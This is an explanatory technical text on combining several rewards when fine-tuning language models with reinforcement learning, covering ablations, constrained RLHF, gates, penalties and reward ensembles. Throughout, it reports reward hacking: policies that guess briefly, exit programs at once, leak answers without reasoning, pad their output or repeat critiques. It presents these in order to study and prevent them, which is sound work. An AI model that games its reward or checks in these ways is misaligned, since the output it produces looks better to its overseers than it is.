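Removing the variety term from the Danish model's reward reduced the share of sentences that parsed only slightly, from 99.5% to 98.5%. But the gap reached 0.22, and perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model, rose from 19.8 to 32.5. A fixed threshold makes a bad result harder to explain away, but 0.22 is barely above it, and the result comes from one random seed.

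### Components that work only together

*CEDAR-GRPO* uses three rewards to train a model to find the best explanation for incomplete evidence. They score the final answer, the share of the evidence that the reasoning covers, and whether the reasoning runs from the evidence to the explanation. The table shows the average improvement over the starting model, in percentage points, on 11 tasks not used in training.

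| Rewards in training | Qwen3, 4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +5.91 | +3.77 |
| Correctness and coverage | +6.37 | +4.29 |
| Correctness and direction | +6.26 | +3.93 |
| All three | +8.15 | +7.31 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding coverage to correctness raised the score by 0.52 points and adding direction raised it by 0.16, but adding both raised it by 3.54. A developer who adds one component at a time would therefore conclude that neither helps much, even though removing coverage from the full mixture lowers the score by 3.38 points and removing direction lowers it by 3.02.

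One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages each component's contribution over the possible orders of adding the components. It is 1.95 points for coverage and 1.59 for direction. But these averages don't show that each component did little without the other. The smaller model shows the same pattern, with gains of 0.46 and 0.35 separately and 2.24 together, so the pattern is less likely to be due to chance.

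Accuracy on new tasks is a sound held-out measure for these comparisons. Salimi and colleagues also report that the reasoning improved, but they acknowledge that this result may be circular, because a language model judged the reasoning in evaluation much as one had in training. They did not train on coverage or direction without correctness, so their table can't show whether those two rewards lead to the kind of exploits that TRACE did on its own.

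An ablation that only removes components can also miss effects of how the reward combines them. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a model to judge long answers, using tools to look up facts. Without a reward for choosing the right tool, the model hardly searched and its judgements got worse. When the tool reward depended on a correct judgement, doubling its weight made little difference. When the tool reward no longer depended on the judgement, the model searched excessively. An ablation that only removed the tool reward would have shown that it was useful, but not that the model could exploit one version of it.

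### Noise and the choice of checkpoint

Small differences between ablated models are often no larger than chance would produce. *Knowledge and Reasoning Augmented Learning for Language Model Assisted Antimicrobial Decision Support* (2025) is unusual in reporting significance tests. It removed four parts of its GRPO setup in turn, three of them reward components, and scored each model on two medical tests.

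| Part removed | JAMA test | P-value | PUMCH test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full setup) | 0.627 | not applicable | 0.841 |
| Higher clipping bound (a limit on update size) | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.790 |
| Credit for partly matching words | 0.605 | 0.380 | 0.808 |
| Repetition penalty | 0.583 | 0.104 | 0.830 |
| Reward smoothing | 0.578 | 0.022 | 0.814 |

The full setup came first on both tests, but only three of the eight differences were significant at the 5% level: reward smoothing on both tests and the clipping bound on PUMCH. If none of the parts had any effect and the tests were independent, eight comparisons would still produce at least one significant difference about a third of the time. Significance tests on finished models also don't usually account for variation between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating the training.

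A single run can be convincing if the failure is large enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, grades each of its ablations by how strong a claim it supports. In one, the developers kept only the F1 term, which measures answer accuracy. The policy collapsed into calling tools repeatedly, and they stopped the run at about step 600. They grade that result as strong, but note that some of the runs with a single component removed had not finished.

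Ablation results also depend on when they are measured. In Kim and Seo's length-only run, the held-out score rose and then fell. The length bonus would have looked beneficial if the ablation had stopped at step 1,000, but harmful if it had stopped much later.

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) reports a similar case in a model that can either reason at length or answer directly. Part of the reward discourages the model from putting long reasoning in answers labelled as direct. When the developers removed that part, the direct answers became much longer, but only after a certain training step, so testing an earlier checkpoint would not have revealed the problem.

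Plotting the held-out measure for every saved checkpoint shows both the peak and the decline in each ablation run. Using only the best checkpoint hides how far quality falls afterwards, while using only the last one makes a component look bad if its run went on too long.

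## Constraints, gates and early stopping

The simplest protection against over-optimisation is to check the held-out measure during training and stop once it starts to fall. With a mixed reward, one stopping time has to suit every component. Suppose further increases in ROUGE start to harm the Harwick summaries after step 300, while increases in the principle score would keep improving them until step 900. Stopping at step 300 would lose that later improvement, but continuing to step 900 to get it would mean 600 steps of damage from ROUGE.

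A developer could instead raise each reward component only to its *turning point*, the value beyond which the held-out measure of quality falls, and then hold it there.

### Finding the turning points

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, which they describe as the first study of over-optimisation in mixed rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. The reward combined METEOR with an intent score. METEOR compares the generated line with the real one, giving credit for shared words, synonyms and similar phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise.

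The held-out measure was also automatic. It averaged three word-overlap metrics (two versions of BLEU, and ROUGE-2) with three measures of varied wording and output length. The team chose these metrics so that Goodhart's law would hold for both rewards, not to model human preferences.

They first looked for each turning point separately. They used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) to train one set of models on METEOR alone and another on the intent score alone, with five random seeds per set and no KL penalty. In both sets, the held-out score rose and then fell.

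A run on one reward covers only the combinations of scores that this reward produces. To estimate the best combination, the team pooled measurements from all the runs and fitted a smooth surface that predicts the held-out score from METEOR and intent together, ignoring regions with little data. The surface peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, which differed from the turning points they had found for each reward separately. They attribute the shift to the correlation between the two rewards. No run reached this peak, so it is a prediction of the fitted surface. Its position changed little when they used 5 held-out checks per run instead of 20.

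### Learning the weights during training

The next step is to train a policy that reaches these values and stays there. The version that worked best keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while each component meets its target:

maximise −KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to vᵢ = θᵢ for every component i

Here vᵢ is the policy's average score on component i, and θᵢ is the turning point. Without the targets, the policy could satisfy the objective perfectly by not changing.

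A standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a *Lagrange multiplier* ξᵢ, a weight that the training program keeps adjusting:

L = −KL(π ‖ π₀) + Σ ξᵢ·(vᵢ − θᵢ)

The program updates the policy to raise L and the multipliers to lower it, with step size η:

ξᵢ ← ξᵢ + η·(θᵢ − vᵢ)

Because the targets are constants, the policy in effect trains on a mixed reward Σ ξᵢ·rᵢ with a KL penalty. The targets determine the weights ξᵢ, so the designer no longer has to choose them.

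This invented example for ROUGE-1 in the Harwick summariser uses a turning point of 0.50, a step size of 2 and a multiplier that starts at 0.

| Update | Average ROUGE-1 | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.46 | +0.08 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.54 | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.58 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

At the third update, ROUGE is already past its turning point, but the multiplier is still positive and keeps pushing ROUGE up. After the fifth update, the multiplier is negative and the policy loses reward for word overlap. Because of this delay, the scores and weights can oscillate around the target.

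Moskovitz and colleagues limited the swings by passing each multiplier through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1. They compared five methods:

| Method | What the policy maximises | Condition on each component |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the scores, with a KL limit | None |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness to the turning points, with fixed weights | None |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | At least its turning point |
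| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the scores, with a KL limit | At most its turning point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Equal to its turning point |

### What the constraints achieved

The two methods that kept the policy close to the starting model, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, reached the highest held-out scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The comparison was fair in tuning effort, because the team used ten runs to choose the weights for ordinary PPO and ten to find the turning points.

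The small difference between the two best methods may come from the form of the constraint. With μ-PPO, a component that has reached its minimum can keep rising as a side effect of training on the other, and the intent score did rise past its turning point. All-PPO did worse, probably because it is trained to maximise scores that its constraints hold down. Its multipliers swung widely during training.

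Targets that were 10% too low gave faster progress at first, but the held-out score levelled off at a lower value. With targets 10% too high, the policy kept raising METEOR and intent beyond the point where this was useful, and the final result was also worse. Turning points found jointly worked better as targets than those found separately. A developer therefore needs fairly accurate targets, and measuring each component alone may not provide them.

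The team also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long as in the tuning runs. The constrained policy was more stable on average, but one of its three runs broke down after about twice the normal length. Its METEOR score dropped below the target, and the held-out score fell with it.

Ten preliminary runs are practical with GPT-2 but not with a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried to find the targets within a single run of double length. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which keeps a small set of candidates, in this case pairs of targets, and repeatedly replaces the worst one. The program trained the policy until it met a pair, measured the held-out score, and used the result to choose the next pair. If the policy did not meet a pair within an eighth of the run, the program scored the policy as it stood.

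This search gave strong results with far less total computation. The problem may have been easy, since the range of achievable pairs was small and one of the initial candidates could already have been good. With BLEU as a third reward, the search still beat PPO with a third as many total training steps. That result is less convincing because BLEU was also part of the held-out score.

The held-out score is the main weakness of the study. In one example, a speaker says that a university turned them down, and the real reply is "I am really sorry to hear that." The six trained models' replies all scored between 0.61 and 0.66, although none expressed sympathy. The ξ-PPO model's reply, "What did you do?", scored 0.65. The experiments are good evidence that constraints can hold two proxies near chosen values and that this can protect a third measure, but not that people would prefer the resulting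 conversations.

All of these methods also use the held-out measure, before or during training. If that measure is human judgement, each check costs money. If it is another automatic score, searching for targets partly optimises that score too, and the score gradually stops being independent of training.

### Later tests of constrained training

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a new method with five baselines, including constrained training. The policy was Alpaca-7B. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a gold model replaced human raters. Here the gold model had 8 billion parameters, and the policy was trained on one of three smaller proxy models.

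The constraint held the proxy reward near its threshold, as intended, but the gold reward kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy's value may not be enough to tell when over-optimisation begins. In the Harwick summaries, for example, the accurate paraphrase has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.54 and the inaccurate self-praising summary has 0.56, so a policy could drift from the first kind of text to the second while its ROUGE score hardly changed.

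A constraint on the score therefore needs something else to select among the texts that satisfy it. In ξ-PPO, the KL objective does this by favouring text close to the starting model's. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), some recent training runs omit the KL penalty, and constraints would probably be less reliable in those runs.

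Dai and colleagues propose restricting the text more directly. They trained the proxy model both to score its training examples and to predict their next tokens, and penalised the policy for using tokens to which the proxy assigned almost no probability. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between answers without such tokens, but on only 58.1% of comparisons between answers with them. Their method reached the highest gold reward of those tested. They used a single learned reward and mention mixtures only as future work.

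They also observed instability in the constrained runs, a known problem with Lagrange multipliers. The usual convergence guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, but a developer wants to release the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) offers a modified update meant to make the final policy converge as well.

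A target that the policy cannot reach causes a different failure. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave a simulated agent an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground. The multiplier for that constraint kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers prevented this, and the bounds used by Moskovitz and colleagues should help in the same way.

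A policy can also satisfy a constraint on an average by mixing behaviours. Suppose it can either copy an editor's summary, with a ROUGE score of 0.9, or paraphrase it, with a score of 0.5. An average of 0.6 then requires it to copy a quarter of the time. A mixed reward with fixed weights and no KL penalty cannot enforce that proportion, because either one option scores higher or the two tie and any proportion is equally good. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a constrained problem whose best policy no weighted sum of the rewards can produce. The paper's remedy is to give the policy the current multipliers as input, so that its behaviour can change as they change.

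Probably nobody would want that solution in a summariser, because a quarter of the readers get a copy even though the average meets its target exactly. Prompts also differ in how high their scores can go, as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) found for text-to-image models. A single target for the average may therefore be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

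### When to stop with an uncertain proxy

A developer without a held-out measure can still decide when to stop training by estimating how far the proxy might be from true quality. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives such a stopping rule from a geometric explanation of why quality rises and then falls.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. For a text generator, a situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. The possible points form a solid shape with flat faces. A reward defines a direction in this space, and a policy's average reward depends only on how far along that direction its point lies. A weighted sum of several reward components also defines a single direction, and changing the weights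 rotates it.

Suppose the arrows for the proxy and for true quality are 60° apart. Training first moves the policy along the proxy's arrow, and each unit of distance raises the proxy by 1 and true quality by cos 60° = 0.5. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the shape and slides along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If this direction is 53° from the proxy's arrow, each unit of distance raises the proxy by only 0.6. The same direction may also be 113° from the arrow for true quality, in which case each unit lowers true quality by 0.39.

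In general, a direction at an angle φ from the proxy raises the proxy by cos φ per unit of distance. If true quality could lie anywhere up to an angle θ from the proxy, the direction is certain to raise it only while φ + θ is below 90°, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop training when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ

where the proxy's arrow has length 1. With θ = 60° the limit is 0.87, so the policy in the example would stop at the face. With θ = 30° the limit is 0.5, and the policy could safely continue.

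The rule is cautious because it protects against the worst case. True quality could equally lie 60° from the proxy on the other side, only 7° from the new direction. Sliding along the face would then raise quality by 0.99 per unit moved, and stopping would give up that gain.

The team tested the rule on small artificial problems, such as finding a path across a grid, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. That figure depends on how the team drew the rewards, but it shows that an imperfect proxy need not lead to over-optimisation. The rule prevented the fall every time, but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the problem.

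The rule would be hard to apply exactly to a language model. There are too many possible situations to enumerate, so the distance between two policies can only be estimated from samples. The developer also has to supply θ, and if the true angle is larger, the rule may give no protection. It is easier to use the observation behind the rule, which is that gains become less trustworthy when each further move away from the starting model adds less reward than the one before. A developer can watch for this by plotting reward against KL distance, although this is not the distance used in the theorem.

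### Products and minimums

Constraints and stopping rules leave the sum of component rewards unchanged. Some developers instead replace the sum with a product, as Kim and Seo did, or a minimum, so that a high score on one component cannot make up for a low score on another.

One invented summary of the Harwick story is detailed and mostly accurate but runs to 51 words. It earns 0.30 on the brevity score, which falls from 1 at 30 words to 0 at 60. A second invented summary reads only "Bridge to close".

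| Summary | Accuracy | Brevity | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Bare | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The bare summary scores higher under the sum, while the detailed one scores higher under the product and the minimum. Under the sum, trading 0.1 of accuracy for 0.1 of brevity leaves the bare summary's score unchanged. Under the product, gaining 0.1 in accuracy raises its score by 0.10, while losing 0.1 in brevity lowers it by only 0.02. The minimum depends only on the lowest score, so making an already short summary shorter doesn't raise it.

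Combining rewards by taking their minimum requires comparable scales. ROUGE is often around 0.3 and BERTScore around 0.9, so the minimum of the two would be ROUGE. Rewards combined as a product can use different units, because multiplying one component by 100 multiplies every product by 100 and leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

Kuaishou GameMind Lab's *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) avoids the question of scale by using three yes-or-no tests. The models play characters in games. After supervised training, their replies were sometimes too long, badly formatted or copied from earlier in the conversation. The reward is

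r = min(r_format, r_length, r_diversity)

The format test checks the markup that separates actions from speech. The length test requires between 1 and 100 characters of speech. A reply fails the diversity test if any of its sentences shares more than 40% of its two-character sequences with an earlier sentence by the same speaker. A reply earns 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise. The table shows scores out of 100 before and after this training.

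| Measure | 8B model, before → after | 4B model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 81.8 → 98.5 | 68.6 → 92.1 |
| Diversity | 85.2 → 94.9 | 85.2 → 93.4 |
| Language quality | 94.7 → 96.5 | 90.0 → 92.6 |
| Consistency with the character | 86.2 → 86.0 | 80.1 → 81.2 |
| Consistency of memory | 82.4 → 80.5 | 73.2 → 67.5 |

Length and diversity improved together, so the policy did not sacrifice one for the other. Memory, which no test covered, got worse in both models. Using the minimum of several scores as the reward keeps the policy from trading one score for another, but it does not protect qualities that none of the scores measure. The minimum was not compared with a sum of the same three tests, so its contribution is unknown.

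A correctly formatted reply such as "Hm." would pass every test, because the diversity test ignores sentences of fewer than five characters and gives full marks if no others remain. The rise in language quality suggests that the policy did not settle on such replies, but it might with longer training.

### The cost in learning signal

A reward given only to outputs that pass every test can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If a policy passes each of three tests 30% of the time, independently of the others, only 2.7% of its outputs pass all three. In a group of eight outputs, the chance that none passes all three is 0.973⁸, or about 80%. All eight then receive a reward of 0, which gives GRPO no training signal. If the reward were the number of tests passed, all eight outputs would tie in only about 0.2% of groups.

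This drawback almost disappears once the policy is competent. If it passes each test 80% of the time, about half its outputs pass all three, and fewer than 1% of groups have identical rewards. Kuaishou GameMind Lab were closer to this case, since they used the minimum to correct faults that occurred only some of the time. A developer whose model rarely passes could start with the sum and switch to the minimum later.

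Taking the minimum of three yes-or-no tests gives the same reward to an output that fails one test and an output that fails all three, even when rewards differ within the group. Multiplying continuous scores preserves more of the difference between such outputs, unless one score is exactly zero.

### Gates

GDPO's length reward is an example of a *gate*, because an answer earned it only if it was also correct. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) explain why a gate can succeed where a sum, or even a minimum, does not. In their example, the main reward is hard to earn, such as one for a correct answer, and the secondary reward is easy, such as one for a short answer. The policy can either try to solve the problem or just guess.

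With one of their settings, 10% of both kinds of output are correct and short. The other guesses are all short and wrong. A further 81% of the serious attempts are correct but long, and the remaining 9% earn neither reward. The average rewards, with equal weights, are:

| Rule | Bare guess | Serious attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Product or minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gate: correct + (correct × short) | 0.20 | 1.01 |

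Guessing earns a higher total reward on average because a guess always earns the brevity reward, although guesses are correct only 10% of the time and serious attempts 91%. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that a policy trained with an idealised version of GRPO always ends up guessing in this situation, even if it starts out mostly making serious attempts. The proof covers every rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike and gives more for one success than for none.

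The proof does not cover a product or minimum, because success on only one component scores zero. But a product or minimum also gives the policy no incentive to prefer the serious attempt, since a long correct answer scores zero, just like a wrong one. The gate rewards any correct answer and adds a bonus if it is short.

In experiments on mathematics and programming with models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, training on the summed reward usually led to the predicted collapse. Some models earned a brevity reward with answers of a few tokens, and others earned a speed reward with programs that exited at once. Models trained with constrained or normalised rewards also lost much of their accuracy. Lowering the weight on the secondary reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

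With Qwen3-4B and a brevity reward, the gated model solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% for the model trained on the sum of the rewards. The gated model kept much of the benefit of the brevity reward, as its answers were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

Li, Woo and colleagues choose the main component by training briefly on each component alone and picking the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. They reason that an exploitable reward quickly pulls the policy towards a shortcut. They selected correctness this way in every setting they tested. A designer of a summariser who used this method might wrongly choose BERTScore, which can leave a policy almost unmoved because the policy fails to learn from it.

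### Multiplying by a penalty

A penalty can act as a partial gate if it multiplies the reward. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, used this to repair SARI, a metric that compares the words a simplified sentence adds, keeps and deletes with those in a reference. Their 7-billion-parameter model often failed to stop at the end of a sentence. The surplus text frequently raised SARI, because it gave the output more chances to contain words that the reference had added or kept. The team trained with GRPO on

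R = max(0, SARI/100 − P_copy) · P_len

P_copy is 0.5 if the output merely repeats the original sentence and the reference does not, and 0 otherwise. P_len is 1 if the output is at most five words longer than the reference, and exp(−4 · excess/reference length) beyond that.

The share of outputs that triggered the length penalty fell from almost 50% to at most 5%, so the multiplier clearly removed the fault. The evidence on quality is weaker. On expert simplifications in Catalan, SARI rose from 43.3 to 44.5 after training on English data, but it did not improve significantly after training on Catalan or Spanish translations of the same data. SARI was also part of the reward, and each version had only one run.

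The formula cuts the reward sharply once an output passes a certain length. For a 20-word reference, an output of 25 words keeps its full reward, while one of 26 words keeps only 30%. The Harwick paraphrase with the useful sentence about buses has 27 words and would keep 25%. A multiplier this strong suits text that runs on endlessly, but it also removes most of the reward from outputs that add only a little detail.

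*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared milder and stricter multipliers. Its model watches a video and lists the emotions shown. The metric ignored synonyms, so extra words were not penalised and could match a correct label by luck, and the model learned to write long lists. The team multiplied the reward by one of three penalties, each of which applies only when m, the number of words in the answer, is larger than n, the number in the correct list.

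| Penalty | Value for n = 3, m = 6 | Final score | Overlong lists | Reward degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 | yes | no |
| log n / log m | 0.61 | 68.05 | no | no |
| n / m | 0.50 | 67.79 | no | no |
| 1 / (m − n + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 | no | yes |

All three penalties stopped the long lists, so the strictest one had no added benefit, and it made the reward itself deteriorate. The version without a penalty has the highest final score because that score comes from the metric that long lists inflate. The logarithmic penalty looks like the safest choice, except when the correct list has one word. In that case log n is zero, and the formula as written gives no reward to a two-word answer.

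### Penalties for known exploits

The most direct remedy is to identify a fault in the policy's output and subtract reward for it. Ichihara and colleagues, for example, penalised output in the wrong language. The policy may then develop another fault that the reward does not cover.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote critiques of answers and was rewarded partly for their similarity to human critiques. When similarity was measured by recall, the model wrote far too many critiques, so the developers switched to F1, which also penalises surplus critiques. Later in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and the similarity reward rose while the reward for reaching the right verdict fell. The developers then instructed the judge to check for repetition first.

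A subtracted penalty must also be large enough to make the exploit unprofitable. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained models to reason about multiple-choice medical questions before answering. Some outputs stated the answer in the section reserved for reasoning, without giving any reasons. Others put the reasoning outside that section. The reward was

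R = 1.0 · correct − 0.5 · leaked answer − 0.3 · misplaced text

The second term measures how closely the reasoning section resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is", and is at most 1. A correct answer with no reasoning can therefore earn 0.5 if it is otherwise well formatted. An honest attempt that reaches the wrong answer earns 0. Multiplying by a penalty, or requiring reasoning before giving any credit, would remove that advantage.

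The table shows how often two 3-billion-parameter models used either exploit on 200 questions from the same source as the training data and 200 from another source.

| Model | Training | Same source | Other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | None | 60% | 57% |
| | Without penalties | 23% | 45% |
| | With penalties | 5% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 | None | 3% | 30% |
| | Without penalties | 11% | 32% |
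| | With penalties | 6% | 36% |

The penalties greatly reduced Qwen's exploit rate on both sets of questions. For Llama, they roughly halved the rate on familiar questions but did not reduce it on new ones. Even on the familiar questions, the rate was still higher than before any training. The difference between 32% and 36% is only eight questions and may be due to chance. Human raters preferred the penalised Llama model's answers to those of the untrained model, but did not compare them with answers from the version trained without penalties. The program detected exploits with the same two checks that supplied the penalties, so it would have missed any third exploit the policy had learned instead.

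## Reward ensembles

A *reward ensemble* can sometimes protect against exploits that the developer doesn't know about, which a penalty cannot do. It consists of several reward models that estimate the same target, such as how well a summary follows the principles. If one member gives an output 0.95 and another gives it 0.35, at least one is wrong. The training program can then discount the score, even though nobody has identified the fault.

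A mixed reward also contains several scores, but they are designed to measure different things. The accurate Harwick paraphrase scores 0.54 on ROUGE-1 and 1.0 on the rubric. Both scores are correct, because ROUGE-1 measures shared words and the rubric checks facts. Lowering the reward whenever these two scores differ would penalise a good summary for using different words.

### Three ways to combine the members

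For k members with scores r₁ to r_k, the usual formulas are:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum = min(r₁, …, r_k)

penalised mean = mean − λ · variance, where variance = average of (rᵢ − mean)²

The constant λ sets how heavily the objective penalises disagreement. Its suitable value depends on the scale of the scores, because multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 and the variance by 100.

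Here are invented scores from three principle models, with λ = 1.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Self-praising summary | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Padded summary | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Two of the three models overrate the self-praising summary, so its mean score is higher than the paraphrase's. The minimum and the penalised mean both rank the paraphrase higher. But the padded summary ranks first under every formula, because all three models overrate it and their scores show no disagreement to penalise.

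### A test with a simulated rater

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three formulas in an experiment modelled on Gao and colleagues' work. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers. The team trained five proxy models, each with 44 million parameters in the main runs, on the same 46,000 prompts. The five differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. Because human annotators often disagree, the team repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels reversed at random.

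They first used *best-of-n selection*, which samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy unchanged. With n as high as 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% better than the average for single reward models, and up to about 75% better when the labels were noisy. The minimum and the penalised mean showed no over-optimisation in either case, but the plain mean did with noisy labels.

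Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. With PPO and no KL penalty, using the minimum or the penalised mean of the ensemble's rewards reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

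Disagreement between ensemble members helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance across members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalised mean. The policy trained on the mean was apparently moving towards text that some members overrated.

Ensembles probably help less with human labels than they did in these experiments, where the label errors were random. People often make the same mistakes as one another, such as favouring longer answers, and every member of the ensemble can learn these mistakes.

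### Sharing one network

A full ensemble has to run every member on every answer. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reduced this computation by giving one network three output heads. The network processes each answer once, each head turns the result into a score, and the reward is the lowest of the three scores.

They compared this three-headed model with a single reward model and with an ensemble of three separate ones, using policies and reward models with 1.3 billion parameters. With the single model, the gold score rose and then fell. Both ensembles avoided most of that decline and reached similar gold scores, but the three-headed model needed less memory and one pass through the training data instead of three.

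Sharing one network among the heads may also reduce protection, since heads that read the same internal representation can differ only in how they use it. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that other researchers compared the two approaches and found that ensembles of LoRA models resisted reward hacking better than separate heads did. LoRA gives each member its own small set of extra weights inside the network.

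### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) asked how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, with only the random seed changed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. They did this for three tasks and three model sizes.

The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 summaries was best.

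Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked best. In best-of-n selection on the Reddit task, the summaries they selected beat the starting model's in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models. In reinforcement learning, training against the pretraining ensembles also led to over-optimisation least often.

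The choice of formula mattered less than in Coste and colleagues' experiment. The mean usually did about as well as any other formula, and the minimum was generally worse. More cautious formulas had a slight advantage on the Reddit task with the smaller reward models. This may explain why they helped so much in Coste and colleagues' experiment, where most of the proxy reward models were even smaller.

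Taking the minimum also requires the members' scores to be comparable, which training on pairs does not guarantee. A reward model trained this way learns only the difference between two scores, so one member could score every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others without changing any preference. The minimum would then always be that member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the loss that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair near zero.

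Even the best ensembles failed to stop several exploits:

- About half of the assistant's answers turned into lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data.
- The Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which made them less specific.

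Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well for text that is hard to classify, but underestimate it for text far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

A simple model makes the limit precise. Suppose each member's score is

rᵢ = true quality + b + eᵢ

where b is an error common to all members and eᵢ is the member's own error, independent of the others, with variance σ². The mean of k members then has an error of b plus a random part with variance σ²/k. Five members remove 80% of the variance due to individual errors and none of b. The penalised mean can't detect b either, because b cancels when the members are compared with one another.

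*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close enough to the true reward on the starting model's outputs, gains on the proxy carry over to the true reward. It then uses this result to derive how fast averaging reward models helps. In the simple model, averaging brings the proxy closer to true quality until the only remaining difference is b.

### Averaging the weights

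Another way to avoid running several models is to average their parameters. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes M reward models from the same pretrained model, then averages them parameter by parameter into a single model. This works only because the M models start from the same weights and stay fairly close together. Averaging models trained separately from scratch would generally produce a useless model.

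In a simplified mathematical model, averaging weights suppresses the quirks of individual training runs more strongly than averaging scores does. If a run learns to use some feature of the text with probability p, that feature is scaled by p in the averaged scores but by p² in the weight-averaged model. A useful feature that 90% of runs learn is therefore scaled by 0.9 with score averaging and 0.81 with weight averaging, while an accidental one that 20% learn is scaled by 0.2 and 0.04. Weight averaging thus raises the ratio between the two features from 4.5 to about 20. Neither method reduces a bias that every run learns, and Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that *WARM* would probably reproduce a preference for length if all its members had one.

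The experiments used the Reddit summaries, with preference labels from a large language model. When 25% of the labels were reversed, averaging the models' weights led to less memorisation of the wrong labels than averaging their scores, and to higher accuracy on new kinds of summaries. In reinforcement learning, a policy trained on six weight-averaged models beat one trained on the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten models delayed the eventual decline further but did not raise the peak.

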